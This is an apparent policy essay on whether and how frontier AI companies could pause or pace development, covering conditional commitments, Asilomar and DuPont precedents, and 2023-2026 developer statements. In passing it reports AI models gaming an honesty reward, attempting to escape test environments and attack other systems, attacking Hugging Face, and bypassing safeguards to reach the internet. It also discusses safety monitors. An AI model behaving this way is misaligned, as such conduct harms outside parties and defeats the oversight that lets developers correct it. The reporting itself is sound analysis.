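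A conditional commitment goes further, because the company promises to slow down or stop if named competitors verifiably do the same. Hassabis and Amodei have said that they would prefer a joint pause, which is weaker than such a promise. Suppose that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to stop large training runs once the other two had made the same promise and inspectors were in place. The first two companies to promise wouldn't have to stop until the third joined, and then all three would stop together. A company that races only because its rivals do has no good reason to refuse such a deal. If other developers could overtake all three, the companies could require those developers to join too, or limit how long the stop lasts.

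A company that promises to stop if its rivals do should name the few rivals that matter, say exactly what it would stop doing, and let someone else judge whether the conditions hold. Otherwise it could promise to stop once every developer on Earth has stopped, knowing that this will never happen. Because competition law may restrict what rivals can agree among themselves, each company should make its promise publicly and involve governments.

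Individuals can make conditional promises too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on capabilities if a stated condition is met, such as enough of their colleagues signing. It argues that this would be a stronger signal than an open letter because the signers agree to make a personal sacrifice. A company would also struggle to replace hundreds of its best researchers at once, though replacing them will get easier as AI does more of the research each month.

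A company that funds research on verification spends money even if no agreement follows, and the results help its rivals as much as they help the company. The sum could be small relative to its other spending. One thousandth of the $895 billion that Anthropic has reportedly committed to compute would be $895 million. But a company could fund this research for years and use the fact that it isn't finished as an excuse to keep racing.

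A company's opposition to its own lobby groups may be a better test of its sincerity than any payment, because it means giving up influence that the company uses for other purposes. The company would publish its position on each AI bill, tell its lobbyists to follow it, and leave any trade association that worked against it. In 2009, Apple and several electricity companies left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate legislation.

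Stopping is the strongest duty, and some people think nothing less will do. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, asks why the leading companies don't "just stop" if they are so worried. Coxon evidently felt he couldn't keep contributing to the race while disapproving of it. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, takes a position between calling for coordination and stopping, which is that companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. He is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. He was responding to a joint statement by heads of state, so he evidently didn't think statements were enough.

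People who think calling for a slowdown isn't enough have a good point about responsibility. A hockey player who wants a helmet rule but plays without a helmet is risking his own head, while an AI company that wants a slowdown but keeps racing puts everyone at risk. Its call doesn't undo the harm it adds in the meantime, and may even help it recruit people who would otherwise refuse to work on dangerous AI.

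If a company's rivals would continue at about the same speed without it, stopping alone does little more than end its own part in the race, though some people think that is reason enough. If the company is setting the pace and its rivals are following, it can't use their behaviour as an excuse and should slow down without waiting for them. Anthropic and its closest rivals are probably somewhere in between. That supports Brakel's demand for immediate limits more clearly than it supports closing the company, and it means a public call for coordination is the least the company should do.

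### Asilomar

The best-known case of researchers halting their own work began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In 1971 he planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

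As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the moratorium. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace it with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. They also kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

The case supports the premise that a call can make joint restraint more likely. Molecular biologists were competing fiercely for discoveries, yet a short letter with no legal force persuaded them to wait. It helped that Berg had already postponed his own experiment, so nobody could accuse him of asking others for a sacrifice he wouldn't make himself.

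But the biologists had a much easier task than AI companies have. Their field was small, and most of them worked at universities and depended on a few public funders that could cut off anyone who ignored the rules. They postponed a few kinds of experiment for months and could do other valuable work in the meantime. Almost nobody had a product to sell, and Genentech, the first major company to use the technology, wasn't founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, whereas many now worked for companies.

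Asilomar also gives Karpf some support. The scientists chose who attended and largely confined the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Many of them hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from regulating them. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while citizens reviewed the risks.

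### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a closer match because it was a company profiting from a dangerous product. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the science but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

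For over a decade, DuPont maintained that the evidence wasn't good enough. America banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while many other countries kept using them. In 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that lobbied against further American limits. The company also cut back research on substitutes when new regulation began to look unlikely.

In September 1986, the Alliance and then DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and American producers feared that Congress would restrict them while their foreign competitors carried on. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

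DuPont's motives were mixed at best. It expected to sell the substitutes, and said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that some Europeans suspected American companies of already having substitutes and wanting the treaty for commercial advantage. Critics likewise accuse Anthropic of seeking commercial advantage. Even if the suspicion was partly true of DuPont, the treaty protected the ozone layer, so a self-interested call for coordination can still be worth heeding.

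It is harder to say how much DuPont's call contributed. The American government was already pressing for strict controls and might have got a treaty anyway. But DuPont's change of position split the industry's opposition and made it harder for other companies to argue that limits were impractical. Consistent with the reverse of Bores's point, dropping its resistance at home probably mattered more than any statement DuPont made.

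DuPont's 1974 promise shows a risk of conditional commitments, because the company itself judged whether the condition was met. In early March 1988, after three senators reminded DuPont of the promise, its chairman replied that the evidence still didn't justify a drastic cut. A NASA-led panel published new findings on ozone loss on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out production. If an independent panel had been the judge from the start, the company might have had to act sooner.

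The comparison with CFCs fails in several ways that make coordination on AI harder. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while AI is nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. DuPont could sell a substitute because customers didn't care which gas kept their refrigerators cold, but nobody has a safe substitute for more capable AI that does the same work. A few factories made CFCs, and officials could track the quantities, whereas a company can improve an algorithm without anyone outside noticing. Scientists could also measure the ozone hole, which grew slowly enough for governments to negotiate after they had seen it.

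## What developers have asked for since 2023 and what followed

The leading AI developers published proposals of their own a little over three years after dismissing a proposed pause. DuPont took twelve years to move from disputing the evidence against its product to supporting international limits on it. The AI developers differ a lot in what they ask of governments, and even more in what they offer to do themselves.

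### The six-month letter

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, both signed the letter (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

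No company announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. OpenAI may have spent part of those six months doing roughly what the signers asked, without changing its plans. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

The executives' public statements changed more than their actions. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence, and suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. Such a limit is close to what people now call pacing, but they gave no figure for it and didn't offer to keep to one. A week later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside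 pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei still thinks the letter made little sense, and so do some people who are more alarmed than he is. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and strongly supports preparing for a slowdown, calls the letter a mistake and an example of the overreach that every important cause produces. Its worst defect was probably that it set a minimum length for the pause but gave no way to check compliance or to test whether six months had been enough.

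### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Turning Point USA, an American conservative group, reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication. The signers included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

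This is a halt, since it has no end date, but it covers only superintelligence. The statement doesn't specify at what point a system would count as superintelligence. No head of a frontier developer signed it. Two weeks later Microsoft set up a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence". The proposed ban was stricter than any earlier request to the industry with broad public backing, but it had no visible effect on what the companies built.

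### Conditional remarks at Davos

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the industry's oldest conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AI with human-level general ability before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Outsiders can't hold OpenAI to this, because the company decides which projects are safety-conscious enough to count.

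In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei, on a panel with him, also wished for more time but thought it would be very hard to make an enforceable deal with America's geopolitical rivals. He argued that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out.

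Hassabis accepted the idea of a pause that everyone joined, while Amodei described a slowdown between American companies after China had fallen behind, which China would have no reason to help with. People often cite these remarks together as two offers to pause, but Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports only that both men thought a slower pace would be safer and that neither could slow down alone. Neither man said what his company would do next. By September Amodei was still proposing coordination between companies in democracies, so he and Hassabis had evidently not reached an agreement.

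### The two posts of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. If there were systems that let developers confirm that others had stopped and prevented anyone from secretly pulling ahead, Anthropic wrote in its post, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

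This comes close to a conditional commitment, but the word "expect" makes it a forecast rather than a promise. The statement also leaves open which developers would have to join. If Moonshot counts as near the frontier, Anthropic's restraint depends on China. If it doesn't, three American companies could come close to meeting the condition alone. Because the necessary systems don't exist, nobody can hold Anthropic to it today. Anthropic did say its research institute would help build them and bring together officials, researchers and other developers to discuss how coordination might work.

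Reports made the post sound bolder than it was. Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic had endorsed "unilaterally tapping the brakes", though Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint one. Fudan University described the post as calling on the major developers to slow down or pause, but Anthropic had asked only for the option to do so.

OpenAI published its own proposal four days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when needed, so that safety research and society's defences could keep up. Altman and Pachocki didn't say how anyone would know when a slowdown was needed, or whether OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did.

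The first of OpenAI's three main goals in the same memo is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expected that AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. OpenAI was therefore asking the world for a way to slow AI development while working on the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. The two aims aren't necessarily inconsistent, because Altman and Pachocki think people can't make enough progress on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) without AI's help.

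In a July Financial Times article, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the best models would give countries a reason to join, which the June memo did not offer. That access would matter much less to China, which has nearly comparable models of its own.

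Amodei also asked for binding rules at home. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises his June essay, which proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the ability to automate AI research. Under his proposals, the government could block unsafe releases. This would restrict selling a model, but a company could still train it and use it internally.

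### What 1,386 employees signed

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees warn about control and competition. Their one request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

The text doesn't ask any company to slow down, now or later. It contains no date, capability threshold or penalty, doesn't specify who would decide to use the tools, and doesn't commit the signers or their employers to anything.

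The letter's vague wording let people with very different aims sign it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban". Another OpenAI employee, who signed hoping for a brief slowdown, promised to fight a permanent pause. Mowshowitz reproduces these comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and defends the wording as necessary to get so many signatures.

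Soares thought the wording was too vague and that phrases such as "strengthen oversight" make the problem sound more ordinary than it is. He argued that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or more than 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. He has a point about the wording, but a request for tools doesn't need to settle how large the danger is. The vagueness is a problem mainly because readers can't tell much from the signatures about how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

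Signing rates also varied between companies. By the evening of publication, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI division, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, and they include salespeople as well as researchers. The share was much higher among senior people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz found no prominent signatory from Musk's company.

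Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI had also just signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign that letter. A model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI's two positions are consistent only if open models stay well behind the frontier. OpenAI says that most open models do.

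A few politicians responded. In Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey backed the employees on 4 August and went further, asking for clear and mandatory rules. A month later, the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the developers to establish a pacing framework among themselves immediately. They wrote, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly, that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees had asked government for help because the companies could not solve the problem themselves, yet these lawmakers in effect asked the companies to do that.

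### Amodei's three steps

Three appeals from the industry followed within about a week in September. Pachocki, an OpenAI scientist, warned that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reports that he wanted voluntary slowdowns and shared safety thresholds, with auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. On 9 September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, committed the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to seeking mandatory national rules and international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". Amodei's essay appeared that weekend.

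Amodei set out three steps, each depending on more people than the last.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer lets the evaluators check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of them.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that parts of this would need government support for legal reasons.
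- **Global coordination.** America and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei ranks possible global agreements by how hard they would be to reach, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting rival countries to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast.

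That comparison leaves out the temptation to cheat, which is stronger under an AI speed limit than under a missile cap, even if each side gives up little by complying. A country that hid a few extra missiles gained little because the other side could still retaliate, but one that secretly kept improving its AI might gain a lot, since each improvement could speed up the next.

### Who agreed and who objected

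Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. He disagreed with Amodei about the law, saying OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. He defined pacing as rapid progress that "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the other reactions. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Over the summer he had suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing one another's new models, because they have the expertise and a reason to find faults. Competitors also have a reason to invent faults, so somebody else would have to judge the results. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Earlier in the year he had proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers.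 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies in charge of it.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordination, saying that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it would face "significant liability" for any harm. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage it does. But if a company expects to be bankrupt or gone after a disaster, liability gives it no extra reason to avoid making the disaster larger.

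Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further. He wants each company to pace itself until it is confident that it is releasing something the market will appreciate, and he sees no need for new laws, because "the market forces are already there". Huang has a financial interest in this debate, since a slowdown might leave Nvidia's chips unsold. Customers will stop buying an AI that deletes their files, but they can't punish a company for a model they have never heard of, and the people that model harms may not be the company's customers. For example, OpenAI was internally testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it never intended to release the most active model.

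China called the push a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei had given China some grounds for thinking so, because he presents pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing America's lead and wants America to keep its controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request that China slow down while staying behind.

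### The answer from Washington

Trump pushed back against the calls, and Bessent ruled out an American pause. On 29 September, the president gathered the heads of the technology companies at the White House for an executive order and a voluntary industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

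Amodei and Lehane had both asked for rules that would bind every frontier developer. The administration instead encouraged developers to police themselves, which they could have done anyway. It did take up part of Amodei's plan, since the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. That part slows development the least, because an evaluator's presence doesn't itself cause delay, although the evaluator may find reasons to slow down.

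### Did Amodei contradict Anthropic's June post?

In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to pause AI development, and that it expected to pause if others did. In November its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that he continued to think stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable".

"Infeasible" fits with the June post, which says that the systems for a credible pause don't exist yet, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with it. Amodei gives three reasons for thinking a pause undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is a reason not to pause alone. It largely disappears in a pause that China has joined and inspectors can check, which is the only kind Anthropic discussed in June. The other two reasons apply even if everyone joins, because any pause would delay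 the benefits, and a pause is unnecessary if developers can make AI safe while they keep building it.

The two texts don't necessarily contradict each other, because Amodei may have been rejecting only the kinds of pause that are possible today. If he meant that a pause would be undesirable even with every rival verifiably taking part, then they do conflict, and Anthropic's expectation in June was wrong about its own chief executive. Until he clarifies which he meant, rivals have less reason than they had in June to trust Anthropic to join a pause, though they have more reason to trust it to join a slowdown, since Amodei's support for one has grown with each essay.

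He added in brackets that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Unlike the June sentence, this doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Lehane made a similar promise that OpenAI will slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard. Both promises are weak in the same way as DuPont's in 1974, because the company decides whether the condition holds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would change its mind, outsiders can't rely much on its promise to stop.

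### What the calls changed

Developers and officials did a good deal after these calls that they had not done before, but much of it had other causes.

| What happened | Which call it followed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI held off training GPT-5 in spring 2023 | The six-month letter | OpenAI's existing plans |
| OpenAI paused some training in July 2026 | The June posts | The attack on Hugging Face |
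| The government restricted new Anthropic and OpenAI models in summer 2026 | The June posts | Fear of the models' hacking abilities |
| OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 | Amodei's essay | The essay, after a summer of incidents |
| The White House accord recommended similar steps | Amodei's essay | Probably the essay and the incidents together |

OpenAI's pause was a real slowdown, and the company had recently asked for the power to slow down, but the pause isn't evidence that such calls work. It began on 20 July, eight days before the employees published their statement, and OpenAI had a security breach to fix. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) also links the company's slower work in August to its safety concerns and its models' hacking. The government's restrictions didn't depend on calls for a slowdown either. Nolan reports that officials made OpenAI delay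 the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after deciding that the model's abilities were like those of the Anthropic models they had already restricted.

The call for evaluators is the best example of one that worked. Altman cited Amodei's proposal and promised to copy it within days, though OpenAI had not announced anything like it before. Anthropic had already committed itself, which made it awkward for OpenAI to refuse while also asking for stricter safety rules. The summer's incidents surely helped, but the specific remedy came from Amodei.

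Incidents don't explain everything the developers said. Anthropic and OpenAI published their June posts weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack. They were worried then about how much of their research AI was already doing. Anthropic's June post probably shaped the July statement, since both call for tools to make a slowdown possible without calling for the slowdown itself. When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it cited its own research from June.

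The calls' broadest effect may be that executives can now talk about slowing down without seeming eccentric. In 2023 Altman treated a pause as a poorly thought-out idea from outsiders. By September 2026 he was arguing that the benefits of pacing outweighed its drawbacks, and OpenAI had put off its public share offering for the year while it worked on safety. But Leicht describes the consensus in Washington and San Francisco as fragile, "waxing and waning by the week", and people who use the same word can easily stop agreeing once somebody proposes a rule.

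No call so far has led two rival developers to slow down together. Anthropic's delay in November, the clearest case of a company slowing down in line with its own appeal, was unilateral.

### Asking for rules and opposing them

Some companies have asked for regulation while lobbying against particular rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that he wanted a government agency to license the most capable models. TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, including by arguing that general-purpose models such as its own shouldn't automatically count as high-risk.

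In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans for any model that cost over $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Musk supported it. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators narrowed the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

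OpenAI's argument for federal rules was reasonable, because fifty different state laws would be a nuisance and safety matters everywhere. But Congress passed no such rules, so in practice the argument favoured having no rules at all. OpenAI has since changed its position. Lehane now wants states to act until Congress does, and hopes they will create a national standard by copying one another's laws.

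Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that set out in 2025 to defeat Bores in his campaign for Congress after he had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), it accepts a responsibility to be clear about how it promotes its views. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

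Lehane also lists independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures that OpenAI supports, although Bores accuses the company of trying to weaken or defeat them there. On the same day, Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them in the past. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The change is welcome, but all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. OpenAI's support would have mattered more while legislators were still deciding what the bills should require.

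## What one company can do alone

No call for a slowdown has yet led two rivals to slow down together, so each company still decides alone how far to hold back. Some of the options protect customers but do nothing about the dangers inside the company.

| What the company does | Danger it reduces | Main cost | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops developing new models | Its own contribution to all of them | Perhaps the whole business | Fairly easily |
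| Pauses some training to fix a fault | Models that learn to cheat or escape | Weeks of research | Only with access to its records |
| Delays its next big training run | Theft or misbehaviour of a stronger model | Part of its lead | Only with access to its records |
| Waits before using a new model for research | Faults passing from one model to the next | A few days of progress | Only with access to its records |
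| Releases a model in stages, or not at all | Misuse and accidents among customers | Sales | They see the release but not the internal use |
| Removes dangerous material from training | Misuse of one skill | Some useful ability | By testing the model |

### Stopping altogether

A company could stop training new models and keep selling the ones it has. The usual objection is that this would mainly change who leads. Lawfare notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue. If they all reason this way, some of them are continuing because of a mistaken belief.

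A company that stopped alone could directly help its rivals. Musk's company, for example, reportedly rents Anthropic a large part of its computing power, and could take those chips back for its own models if Anthropic stopped.

The opposing argument is that a costly stop is the most credible alarm a company can raise, because few people would dismiss a warning as marketing if the company gave up most of its value to make it. After Anthropic's June essay, a writer on an online forum proposed that the company stop capabilities work for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask the others to join. The writer expected this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google, and saw little danger that Meta or the Chinese developers would catch up in so short a time. The second expectation looks too hopeful, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December and a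 three-month stop could use up nearly all of that lead.

There is a small precedent for a company alarming officials by giving up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. But Anthropic had also shown that the model was very good at hacking, which may have alarmed officials more than the lost sales did.

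Another forum contributor wrote a fictional news story, also in April, in which Anthropic halts training and says only that its safety techniques aren't adequate for such capable models. AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion in two days, and five countries quickly sign a joint statement. Several readers found the governments' reaction implausible. One argued that the company has already failed if newspapers have to ask why it stopped, because powerful people don't take unusual steps without seeing proof. OpenAI's board learned this in 2023, when it dismissed Altman with a vague statement about his candour and had to take him back within days.

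A different reader sketched a version in which Anthropic has proof. Anthropic discovers that its newest model is misaligned and that its monitoring can't be trusted to catch the model. It spends weeks trying every fix it has, using up half of a two-month lead. When the fixes fail, it asks outside testers to review the evidence, presents it to rival developers, who have been seeing similar faults, and then asks Congress to make everyone stop. This seems much more likely to work, because Anthropic would be relying mostly on evidence to persuade others, and stopping would show that it believed that evidence.

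It also suggests keeping a full stop in reserve. One critic said that a company can make this move only once and that others would be very unlikely to follow. Investors and researchers who left wouldn't all come back, and safety research needs expensive computing too. A supporter of stopping replied that Anthropic's lead isn't worth protecting. On this view, if a clever enough AI can solve alignment, any leading company will use it for that, since nobody wants to lose control, and if alignment is too hard for everyone, it doesn't matter who leads. This argument leaves out the case in between, where a careful company succeeds and a careless one fails, and Anthropic's whole strategy is a bet on that case.

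Whether a company reduces the risk of catastrophe by stopping alone depends on how likely the others are to follow and how careful its rivals are. In the invented example of a careful company that is certain to be first, its AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, which a joint 12-month delay cuts to 7.1 percent. Suppose that if the company stops and nobody follows, a rival builds the AI with a 20 percent risk. If p is the chance that the stop leads to the joint delay, the overall risk is 7.1p + 20(1 − p) percent, which is below 10 percent only when p is above about 78 percent. If the rival's risk is 12 percent, p has to be above about 41 percent. If the rival is exactly as careful as the company, any chance of a joint delay makes stopping less risky than continuing.

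The case against a company stopping alone depends mostly on how much worse its rivals are, and the company making that judgement has an incentive to think badly of them.

A full stop would at least be easier to check than the alternatives. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the company's computers were idle or serving customers, not decide which kinds of research were allowed.

### Pausing to fix a fault

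Companies have been much readier to pause one kind of work while they repair something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several such pauses. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and was gaming a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, because staff had been producing new tasks faster than they could check them. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use as broken or easy to cheat on, and put them back only after fixing them.

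To find out what such faults do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments from its own collection. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, and it tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons. The same model without this training behaved much better. The experiment concentrated the faults, so their effects would probably be weaker in a normal mix of environments. Even so, removing them seems worth a month without new tasks.

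The April freeze didn't prevent the incidents that came to light in July. Afterwards Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold well beyond that, until it had tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date as 28 August.

Some of the burden of slowing down alone is permanent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and its actions, and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. These monitors use roughly 20 percent as much compute as the models they watch, so a company that runs them is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, even after the pause ends.

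Pausing also has commercial benefits. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several of the company's safety leaders had just left.

That article contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence, a few days earlier, that it didn't need to pause its most capable models. But Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some training for several weeks, so its pause had probably begun by the time the article appeared. If reporters who follow these companies daily couldn't tell which of them had slowed down, rival developers probably couldn't either, and a pause they can't see doesn't encourage them to match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI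 training following rogue agent hacks*. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and to work on its alignment. No accident forced this delay, whereas OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September only after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

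Lifland's group estimated that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can spend that time improving their methods, which will benefit the January run. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the schedule, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

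The second measure is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successor, though safety and security work can start at once. If a company produced a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 percent of the cycle, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would cover 50 to 75 percent.

These percentages overstate the slowdown, because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait. If research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, a wait of w days delays research by w(1 − 1/g) days.

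| Wait | Share of a 120-day cycle | Cost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Cost if 50% faster | Cost if twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 50% | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 75% | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |

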